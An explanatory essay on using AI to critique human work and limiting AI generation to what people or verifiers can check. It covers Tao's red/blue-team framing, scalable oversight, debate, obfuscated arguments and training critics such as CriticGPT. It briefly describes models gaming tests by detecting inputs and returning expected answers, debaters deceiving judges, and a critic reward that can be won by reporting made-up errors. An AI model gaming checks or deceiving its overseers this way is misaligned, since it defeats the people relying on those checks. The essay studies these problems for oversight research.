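# Using AI to review human work, and limiting AI output to what can be checked

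## Let AI review human work, and build only what can be checked

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce skilled work, such as a proof, a program or a research paper. They can also point out possible errors in work a person has produced. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) propose using AI fairly freely to review human work, but letting it create new work only as far as people or automated verifiers can check the result. Tanya Klowden comes from the study of art and Terence Tao from mathematics. They use mathematics as a "sandbox" for ideas about AI that may hold in other fields, partly because mathematicians have an unusually firm way of settling whether an argument is right.

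A generator is a model that produces work. A critic is a model that reads work and reports errors in it. The critic's report, called a critique, consists of separate claims that something is wrong. The same model can serve as either a generator or a critic, so the rule concerns how people use a model, not which model they buy.

### From cybersecurity to mathematics

Klowden and Tao borrow their terms from computer security, where a blue team defends a system against attackers and a red team probes it for weaknesses. They broaden both terms, so that blue-team use of AI means generating new content and structures, and red-team use means verifying, testing or maintaining that content. AI companies also use "red teaming" to describe people attacking a model to expose its faults, but here the model probes human work.

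Tao had made the comparison eight months earlier, in a late July 2025 post on Mathstodon, a social media server for mathematicians. The mathematician John Baez (2025) discussed the post on 27 July in *Terry Tao on duality in logic*. Two days later, the grugq (2025) reprinted its opening lines in *July 29, 2025*, an issue of a security newsletter.

In the post, Tao described the two teams as mirror images, or "dual" in mathematicians' language. A blue team's output is only as strong as its weakest part. A house with a locked door and an open window is insecure, and the good lock may make matters worse by giving the owner false confidence. A red team's output adds up. qsort, in *The Dual Roles of Blue and Red Teams in Cybersecurity*, summarized this by saying that a report listing one serious vulnerability and one trivial one is more useful than a report listing only the serious one. Tao concluded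 that an unreliable contributor, human or machine, often does more good on the red team, where experienced members can filter what it produces. Many proposed uses of AI at the time, such as writing code, put it on the blue team. Tao suggested that AI might do better "critiquing the output of blue team human experts", and said he used it that way on his own arguments, code and slides.

If a proof has 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and each added step lowers it. By contrast, if three reviewers work independently and each has only a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and each added reviewer raises it.

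In the Hacker News discussion *Tao on “blue team” vs. “red team” LLMs*, readers objected to the weakest-link claim. They pointed out that security engineers build in layers, and that a strong door stops an intruder who has to pass through both it and a weak one. Another reader replied that a door and a window are on the same layer, so an intruder can get in through whichever is weaker. Proofs are mostly like the door and the window, because mathematicians usually prove a lemma, a smaller result on the way to a larger one, once and then rely on it repeatedly. A second, independent proof of the same lemma would add a layer, but few papers include one.

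### What each kind of mistake costs

Suppose a mathematician is writing a long paper that depends on a lemma near the beginning. A critic reports that the lemma is false and offers a counterexample. The mathematician works through the counterexample, finds that it breaks one of the lemma's assumptions, and goes back to writing. The false alarm took an hour to check, but the paper is as sound as before.

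Suppose instead that a generator supplied the lemma, and that it is false but nobody notices. Every theorem in the paper that uses it then lacks a valid proof, and so does every later result that uses those theorems. The loss grows for as long as the error stays hidden, and much of it affects people who had no part in the decision to use AI. Unlike a false alarm, which directs someone to a specific place in the text, a false lemma gives nobody a reason to check it.

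Klowden and Tao add a reason why AI errors are hard to notice. Experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", their impression of it before they check individual steps. This works fairly well on human writing, because people with poor mathematical judgement tend to show it in other ways in their text. Referees rely on smell heavily, since papers in some fields are now routinely over a hundred pages long and few people check every line. It is a less reliable guide to AI writing, because developers design models to produce text that resembles correct human proofs as closely as possible. An AI-written argument can therefore seem flawless while depending on a blunder such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

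Reading critiques still takes time. Phillips reports that researchers at the charity evaluator GiveWell spent about 75 minutes reviewing AI output for each health intervention they examined. That covers a whole batch of critiques, so it fits the rule's assumption that people can sort them in a reasonable time, at least when someone competent does the sorting. The assumption fails if the reader cannot recognise a false alarm. An author who changes a correct lemma on an AI critic's advice may introduce an error, and the AI is then in effect building the work as well as reviewing it.

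A critic can be judged by its recall, the share of the errors present that it reports, and its precision, the share of its reports that are real errors. If a paper contains ten errors and a critic makes twenty reports, six of them correct, its recall is 60% and its precision is 30%. The other fourteen reports are false alarms, which waste an hour here and there. The four errors the critic missed stay in the paper unless someone else finds them.

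If an AI critic misses an error, the paper is no worse than it was, provided nobody behaves differently because the critic has read it. People sometimes do, however. Suppose a referee working alone catches 70% of the errors in a paper. With a critic that independently catches half of them, the pair catches 85%. But if the referee relaxes because the critic has already read the paper, and catches only 30%, the pair catches 65%, less than the referee caught alone. The harm comes from assuming that whatever the critic didn't flag is correct. In qsort's summary, Tao's post already included the safeguard that unreliable reviewers help only when they add to the work of reliable ones and do not replace it. Klowden and Tao, too, call reviewing only "relatively safe".

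### How far AI may build

The second half of the rule lets AI build, but only what can be checked. Klowden and Tao consider it unsafe to trust AI with any structural task that the red team can't verify. One reason is "stochastic unreliability", meaning that a model's output varies partly by chance, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good. The other is a lack of groundedness, meaning that models learn from human-made data and have no direct contact with the world the data describe.

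How much people can safely ask of AI depends on what they can check, so the same request can be acceptable for one person and reckless for another. A programmer who asks a model for a short script to clean up a spreadsheet can read the script and try it on rows where the right answer is obvious. Someone who cannot read code and does not know what the cleaned spreadsheet should contain can do neither. The mathematician Ann Dooms, in a newspaper column about a conversation with Tao, writes that you may let AI be the blue team only if you can fully evaluate and refine the end product yourself. Tao's safer option, as Dooms relates it, is to create the work yourself, hand over specific tedious tasks, and bring in AI as the critic. One reason is that people who stop doing the difficult part of their work gradually lose the skill to do it, and with it the judgement that checking requires.

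The checker can also be a program. A formal verifier accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, and mathematicians increasingly use one called Lean. It can check far more steps than a person would have the patience for, but a person must still confirm that the formal claim matches the one they meant to prove. A stronger checker therefore lets people generate more with AI. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* quotes Tao as saying that the amount of automation you can use before the output turns to slop is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is".

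Software tests complicate the division between the teams. A test is a small program that runs another program and compares the result with what should have happened, so Klowden and Tao's definition places it on the red team. In the Hacker News discussion, one programmer trusted models to add tests almost indiscriminately, since a bad test is easy to delete. Another, with experience of old codebases, called that harmful because when a test fails years later, nobody can tell whether it has caught a bug or was wrong from the start. The second programmer has the stronger argument for any test that stays in the codebase, because other people will rely on it as they rely on the code. A test that someone runs once, reads and throws away is much more like a critique. In practice, whether anyone will build on a contribution matters more than which team it is assigned to.

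A third programmer preferred the opposite arrangement, writing the tests and leaving the code to the model. This follows the rule only if the tests are good enough. The first programmer had often seen models write code that detected a test's input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A check has to catch the errors that the generator actually makes, and passing a weak check is little evidence that the output is correct.

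### When the people judging cannot see the errors

People's ability to check a model's answers matters during training as well as afterwards. Developers commonly show people several answers from a model, record which they rate highest, and train the model to give more answers like those. When raters cannot see an error, a wrong answer that looks good gets the same reward as a right one, so the training does nothing to remove such errors and may make them more convincing.

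Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work too hard or too plentiful to judge unaided. A critic is one such method. If it points a rater to a faulty step on page 30, the rater can mark down an answer that would otherwise have passed. A good critic connects the two halves of Klowden and Tao's rule because it expands what a person can check, and therefore what a generator may build.

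The critic is also a language model, so it may share the generator's weaknesses. Two models trained on similar data can miss the same mistake, and calculations that treat them as independent reviewers then overstate how reliable the review is. Klowden and Tao allow the red team to consist of humans or automated tools, but the automated tool they name is the formal proof assistant, which checks proofs by fixed rules. A second chatbot that finds no errors does not give the same assurance.

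### A rule for the medium term

Klowden and Tao present the rule as temporary and describe three periods. In the present, they compare AI to vanilla extract, which improves a cake in small amounts and ruins it in large ones. A person might, for example, have a model suggest better grammar or a structure for a list of points. The division into red and blue teams belongs to the medium term, when AI is so widespread that opting out is hard but its output is still unreliable. In a more distant future, they suppose, AI might match or exceed human experts "in all practical dimensions", and this way of managing its risks would become obsolete.

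That last condition is demanding, and it requires more than the ability to solve hard problems. AI has improved at solving them. In September 2024 Tao compared working with an OpenAI model to advising a mediocre graduate student. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's own forum, reports that by March 2026 he considered current models "ready for primetime" in both subjects. *AI × LEARNING* (Yisu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians about First Proof, an independent challenge in which AI solved seven of ten new research problems to a publishable standard, for between $10 and $1,000 each. But if an AI answers all ten problems and gets seven right, someone still has to determine which answers are correct.

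Even if a model matched the experts, its work would still need checking. Mathematicians referee the work of excellent colleagues, and Klowden and Tao note that errors are common in the published literature. But the reason for holding AI to a special limit would no longer apply, and its work could face the same scrutiny as anyone else's if there were enough people to review it. Tao sees the shortage of reviewers as a growing problem. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he said that people can generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem and then have to evaluate them all.

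Tao has since proposed a stricter test, under which authors would publish a result only if they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Tao would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete "even if it has been formally verified". Readers disputed this in another online discussion, *Tao's Rule of Thumb (which applies very well to software)*. Some held that a verified proof is a proof whether or not anyone understands it, and that people could still build on it. Others answered that mathematicians want proofs for the understanding they bring. The earlier rule does not settle the argument, because it requires only that someone can establish that the work is correct, and a formal verifier may be able to do that for a proof nobody can follow.

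## When checking is easier than producing

Anyone who follows Klowden and Tao's rule has to judge how hard a piece of work will be to check before asking an AI for it. Sometimes the check is very easy. For example, a person looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8051 can divide it by each prime number in turn, and will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. This check works no matter how the answer was found or how often its source is wrong about other things.

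The gap between finding factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them from the product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* adds sudoku, which is slow to solve but quick to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though other people can quickly tell whether it works. The website is a less convincing example because visitors can see whether their photos load but can't see whether the site leaks their passwords.

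### Finding one flaw and ruling out every flaw

Computer scientists describe the gap with two classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" when given evidence, called a certificate. For example, 83 is a certificate that 8051 has a factor other than 1 and itself. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make their "yes" answers quick to check but slow to find.

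Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, apply the analogy to training AI. Tasks that people can do themselves, such as labelling a photograph, correspond to P. Getting an oddly built robot to do a backflip corresponds to NP, because people cannot show it how but can recognise a good backflip.

The analogy does not hold for claims that something is absent. If someone says that 8053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, there are no factors to multiply. The obvious check is to try all 24 primes up to 89, which is as much work as finding the answer. Similarly, one input that makes a program give a wrong answer proves that it has a bug, but to prove by testing that it has none, you would have to try every input. For a program with two 32-bit numbers as input, that would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

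An argument that covers every case can replace a case-by-case search. Mathematicians have fast tests for whether a number is prime, and have proved that the tests work. A formal verifier can check a proof that, for every possible input, a program meets its specification, which is a precise description of what the program must do. Without such an argument, passing every test shows only that the program works on the inputs someone tried.

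This imbalance makes critics useful. A referee has to search a whole paper to find out whether anything is wrong with it. If a critic reports that the inequality on page 12 fails when x is negative, the referee can check that by trying a negative x. But if the critic reports nothing, the referee still has to search the whole paper.

### Critiques of summaries

In an early test of this idea at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They then asked labellers, people paid to assess this kind of text, to list as many faults in a summary as they could. Some labellers worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from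 people summarising honestly, and from people who had planted a subtle error and later judged whether the labellers had found it.

| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labellers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Planted errors found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid (planted-error summaries) | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary (planted-error summaries) | 0.62 | 0.96 |

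Labellers with help found many more of the planted errors, and the share of their critiques that were valid hardly changed, so they were not just accepting whatever the model produced. They still missed more than half of the planted errors, on a task that took them about ten minutes at most. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor faults, usually omissions from the summary. The critic was trained only to imitate critiques that people wrote, whereas OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a critic for code, on people's ratings of its critiques.

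The same researchers also asked whether a model that can tell that an answer is poor can show a person why. They compared three abilities of one model on the same scale:

- To measure generating, they took one answer from the model and rated its quality.
- To measure discriminating, they took two answers, had the model estimate how likely each was to contain a flaw, and rated the one it preferred.
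- To measure critiquing, they took two answers, had the model criticise both, had people judge how serious each valid criticism was, and rated the answer that came off better.

If a model could put every flaw it detected into words, the third method should pick answers at least as good as the second. On summaries it picked worse ones, by about the same margin for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues took this to suggest that models have relevant knowledge they do not express in critiques. The evidence is only suggestive, because the model may have relied on cues such as writing style that are common in poor answers but are not flaws themselves. On two of four artificial tasks, including addition, critiquing did better than discriminating.

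This is another reason not to treat a critique that names no errors as strong evidence that the work is correct. It may help to ask the model separately how likely the work is to contain an error. If it gives a high probability but names no error, the work is worth checking more closely.

### Scoring non-experts against experts

Studying how AI can help people who cannot judge an answer requires someone who can tell whether they ended up with the right one. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task where the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and doctors then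 assess how well they did.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed the design at Anthropic and tried a simpler version that used published answer keys instead of the experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. One group had specialist exam questions, and the other had questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story. With the assistant, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

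Each group had five people, and the researchers dropped the best performer from each because that person had beaten the model without help. On the exam questions, the person they dropped had scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others. This was reasonable in a study of people who know less than the model, but it left only four people per task. The result shows that people can get more out of an unreliable model than they would by accepting its answers, but not that they could tell which of their final answers were wrong.

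### Debate

Critiques can be wrong too. In the summary experiment people could usually sort the valid ones from the rest, but a critique of a long proof may be as hard to judge as the proof. Irving and colleagues proposed to deal with this by letting a second model answer the first, as follows:

1. Two AI models, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
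4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave more true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every feature of Alaska and Bali, because each model picks the point most likely to change the judge's mind. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

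Debate can help a judge assess claims that something doesn't exist. "Alaska is the best destination" means that no better one exists, which the judge could not establish alone. But if the opposing debater would win by naming a better destination and is good at finding them, failing to name one is evidence that there is none. In complexity theory, two turns settle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, the judge still accepts x?", which go beyond NP. If the number of turns can grow with the question, debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

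For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her figures add up to 173, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong figure, and Alice has to split it again. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done ten additions and one primality check instead of counting the primes.

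The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". As first evidence, they offered a small experiment in which two programs, one honest and one not, argued over which handwritten digit was in a picture. The programs took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. When the judge saw six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The researchers expected human judges to be less reliable, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.

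### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice got wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates about physics that they ran in 2020 with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often build long arguments for a false answer that the honest debater knew were wrong without being able to find the error. The paper calls these obfuscated arguments.

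Factoring again gives the simplest example. Quick tests show that RSA-2048, a very large number, is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of those statements must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would need to know roughly where a factor lies. Doing this each time the range is split again would amount to factoring the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

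But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, one side tells the judge that a complicated argument is probably sound, and the other says it probably contains an error. Spot checks do not help much. If one step in a 10,000-step argument is wrong, checking 100 steps at random gives a 1% chance of finding it. In the factoring example, an honest debater might persuade the judge that the other side's approach is suspicious, but in the physics debates the false arguments looked much like the true ones.

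Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument in a debate only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or if it would still hold with a few flaws. This limits what experts can pass on. An experienced physicist may be rightly 90% sure of an answer from a feel for similar problems, but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

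The debaters could avoid this problem by writing out their whole argument in steps people can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short and changes Bob's task. Alice, now called the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his probability is too high or too low, says which, and they repeat the process with that claim. At the last level, a human judges the claim. Alice gains when Bob's estimate is off in the direction she named and loses when it is off in the other.

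Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, only one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains nothing, and betting the other way does no better. Hiding the flaw from Bob therefore doesn't help Alice unless she can find it herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice cannot exploit, using not much more computation than she does.

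They also need an honest Alice to be able to win, so they make two assumptions. The first is that the model can correctly answer every smaller question that its argument raises. The second is stability, which limits how much the conclusion can depend on any one part. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number that is smaller for sturdier arguments. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies favour the drug has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A proof that needs all of its 50 steps has ρ = 50.

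Prover-estimator debate stops false arguments from winning by obfuscation, but it also rejects true arguments that are not stable. Long mathematical proofs are often unstable. The method could also require a lot of computation. The guaranteed limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each split, so splitting claims into ten parts multiplies the limit by about a billion. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed an error in how the first version of the main theorem defined stability. So far the result is a theorem about idealised debaters, not evidence that debates between today's models work.

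### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition behind this work is close to circular. People who think about NP problems notice that checking is easier than solving, but NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

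One reader offered an example closer to 8051, in which producing is easier than checking. You can make a number that is the product of two primes by multiplying two primes, but to check that someone else's number is of that kind, you have to factor it. Checking is harder here because only the person who made the number has the factors. If they supply the factors too, the check is quick again.

Several replies build on this point. One is that people who delegate work can reject what they get. If someone asks for a program that stops and receives one that nobody can understand, they can ask for a simpler one or for a proof. Another reader conceded that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but said it is quite easy to confirm a correct report of one, which is what AI reviewers would supply. That reader had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking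 malicious code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once someone pointed it out.

Wentworth answered that errors people cannot recognise would be hard to notice, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. On this view, reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. The problem gets worse if the producer is trying to fool the checker. Another reader pointed out that fixing one reported problem after another never justifies believing that no problems remain.

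Being able to send work back helps when the checker notices that something is hard to follow, but not when the work seems clear and is wrong. As the first section described, AI-written proofs can be like this. The replies are therefore strongest for short work in a standard form and weakest for long, fluent work that the checker has no reason to question.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth identifies this as the main disagreement with Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate proposal, about whether people can hand AI alignment research to AI. Wentworth says close study shows that most goods in an ordinary house are worse than they could be, in ways the buyer never noticed. Fridge buyers, for example, cannot even write down what would make a fridge best for them by their own long-term values. For outsourced code, Wentworth adds, writing a specification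 precise enough for a formal verifier can take as much work as writing the code.

The fridge example shows that checking can be hard, but not that it is harder than producing. A buyer who can't spot a poorly designed compressor couldn't design a better one. For someone deciding whether to buy, it may be enough that the fridge is better than anything they could build. Klowden and Tao's rule requires more, because a check that is easier than doing the work may still miss important errors. Wentworth's examples are therefore a stronger objection to careless use of the rule than to the rule itself.

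### Do people with less knowledge judge better with AI arguments?

Some recent experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on claims about COVID-19. The judges were members of the public, some with mainstream views and some sceptical of the scientific consensus. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among judges who read a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who heard from a single adviser. The adviser lowered accuracy more among judges with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

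Debate did better here largely because a one-sided case can mislead judges. A critique is also one-sided, so a non-expert may judge it better after reading the best reply, which another model can write. Even after reading a debate, these judges were wrong on three claims in ten.

Whether debate helps also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people corrected their mistakes through debate, but weaker models acting as judges did not. When Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, was the judge, its accuracy was no different after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Its confidence fell in every condition, including some in which its accuracy rose, so changes in its confidence were a poor guide to whether it had improved. People who want to save time by having a cheaper model settle disputes between a generator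 and a critic should first test it on disputes whose answers they know.

### Questions to ask before handing over a task

The answers to a few questions give a fair idea of whether a task is checkable.

| Question | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim that something exists, or that nothing does? | This program crashes when the input is 0 | This program never crashes |
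| Can the producer supply evidence that makes the check cheap? | A large number with its two prime factors | The same number without them |
| Would the conclusion survive one mistake? | A finding that many separate studies support | A proof that needs every one of its lemmas |
| Can you say in advance what a good result is? | A timetable in which nobody has two classes at once | The fridge that best suits your life |
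| Can you refuse anything you can't follow? | A script that can wait for a simpler version | A repair that has to go live tonight |
| Could someone gain by hiding an error? | A colleague's honest draft | Code from an unknown contributor |

Some parts of an AI's answer can be easy to check while others are hard. Suppose a school asks an AI for a timetable. A short program can confirm that no teacher, pupil or room is double-booked, so the school can accept that part from any source. If the AI also claims that no timetable could have fewer free periods, the school would need a proof or its own search to confirm it. The school can still use the timetable without confirming that claim, as long as it doesn't rely on it. It will probably have to try the timetable to find out whether pupils like it.

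A person can often change a task to make it easier to check. One of Wentworth's readers gave the example of websites that let visitors post formatted text. HTML, the code web pages are written in, can hide harmful instructions, and it is hard to be sure that a given piece is safe. Many sites therefore don't accept HTML from visitors and instead offer a much simpler notation that can produce headings and links but little else. A person can restrict an AI in the same way, for instance by asking for a spreadsheet formula instead of a program, or for a proof that uses only results from a named textbook.

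## Training a model to find errors

Developers train critics, models that specialize in finding errors, because general-purpose chatbots often accept work that only looks right or object to work that is fine. Training a critic means rewarding good critiques over bad ones, so someone has to be able to tell them apart. This is difficult because critics are most needed where people can't easily find every error themselves. OpenAI's 2022 critic for summaries was trained to imitate critiques that people had written, so it had little chance to learn about errors that people overlook.

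### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Someone who has put an error into a piece of work knows exactly where it is. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used this to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews short programs, mostly in Python. It quotes the parts of a program it objects to and comments on each. They trained it in five steps:

1. Contractors edited subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
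2. They ran an existing critic on the altered program, to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. They ranked four critiques of the program, three from models and one made up of their own bug descriptions.
4. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a critique.
5. They trained the critic by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a high score, in this case from the reward model.

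The second step made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even though the researchers did not strictly enforce it. They replaced the critic in that step twice, which meant that many of the bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

After this training, the critic missed fewer planted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did. It had also become more cautious, so more of its reports were correct. However, its critiques could be less thorough than ChatGPT's on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. To get longer critiques without many invented bugs, the researchers added a search that runs each time the critic reviews a program. The search makes the critic quote a passage, generates four possible comments, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends each of those in four ways, and repeats this until it has 28 critiques. It selects the critique with the highest total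 of its reward score and a bonus for each passage it quotes.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per comment, the totals are 1.1 and 0.95, so the short critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, so the long one does. A larger bonus therefore raises recall but also adds more invented bugs. Users can change the bonus without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help human raters most.

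### Why planted bugs make better training data

If the contractors had instead ranked critiques of unaltered programs, they would not have known what was wrong with each program and might have preferred whichever critique was better written. They might not have been able to tell whether an obscure claim about a Python library was true, and they could easily have overlooked a serious bug that every critique missed. Many of the programs would have had no serious bug.

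Whether a critique mentions a planted bug is an important question with a clear answer. Raters agreed on this more often than on whether a critique was thorough or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often about which of two critiques was better overall. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without any planted bugs, the critics did far worse, even on ChatGPT's own bugs. GPT-4 judged the critiques in that comparison in place of human raters.

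The disadvantage is that people plant different bugs from the ones models make. The contractors' bugs were more severe and harder to find than those earlier raters caught in ChatGPT's programs, and CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the contractors' bugs. If a law firm trained a critic on mistakes its lawyers planted in contracts, the critic might also learn to leave out mistakes the lawyers didn't think of.

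McAleese and colleagues suggested having models plant the errors. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics, using two copies of one model. One copy alters a correct step in a solution, and the other, the critic, tries to spot the altered step. To confirm that the alteration is an error, another model tries several times to finish the solution from each version of the step. The researchers keep the pair only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. The critic gains a point if it catches the error; otherwise the other copy gains one. The critic trains on equal numbers of examples it judged correctly and incorrectly.

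After two rounds, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The rounds needed no new human labels, but the method works only for problems with known answers. The higher score also does not show that the critic can explain an error correctly. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) sets up a similar contest between a model that makes up false statements and one that detects them, so that the false statements become harder to detect as the detector improves.

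### What CriticGPT achieved

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons on programs with naturally occurring bugs. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than paid reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They tended to write fewer comments than the models, and some did not know the libraries a program used. McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely beat the models, but the reviewers in the study were the contractors OpenAI relied on.

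Some contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, so the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments. Critiques by people working without CriticGPT had the fewest invented bugs and nitpicks.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they showed its critique to a second rater, and in 24% of these cases the second rater found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The 24% is a share of the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, not of all the "flawless" answers.

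CriticGPT's predecessors helped much less with competition programming. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, and seeing a critique of each did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers had sampled a large number of solutions from ChatGPT to find wrong ones that were hard to recognise, but the critic had only one attempt at critiquing each. A critic may need more attempts when the work it reviews was chosen as the best of many samples.

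The earlier summary experiments suggested that models detect flaws they do not describe. McAleese and colleagues often found the reverse with code. They trained a separate model to predict whether someone had altered a program. In the tenth of cases where its predictions were most confidently wrong, critic models still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A low predicted probability of error is therefore no reason to skip the critique.

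### Correct verdicts with false reasons

A planted error shows whether a critic found one particular mistake, but not whether its other claims are true. Training a critic only to say which step is wrong has the same limitation. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted critics to do more than repeat a solution's reasoning and agree with it. They had a large model criticise each step of a solution, then either check the step in a different way or criticise its own first critique. They trained a much smaller model on about 4,500 of the results, then used reinforcement learning on steps labelled right or wrong. The smaller model located errors better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chatbot model in 2024.

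However, the critic makes a mistake in the example chosen to show its strengths. The problem asks for four consecutive positive even numbers, starting with x, whose sum is a perfect square, y². The solution says, with little justification, that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be multiples of 4. The critic calls this wrong because y only has to be even. But the sum is 4x + 12, and because x is even, it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8. So y can't be a multiple of 4 and must be 2 more than one, which makes the solution's claim true. For example, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36 = 6², and both 4 and 8 are multiples of 4. It is fair to object that the step lacked an argument, but the critic's reason was false.

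*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a way to train a critic to find errors in AI-written proofs. Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The critic then listed the proof's flaws and gave its own score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores, provided it used the right format. The reward didn't depend on whether the listed flaws were real. If a proof scored 0 because of a false lemma in step 4, the critic could report a nonexistent error in step 2, give the proof 0, and receive the full reward.

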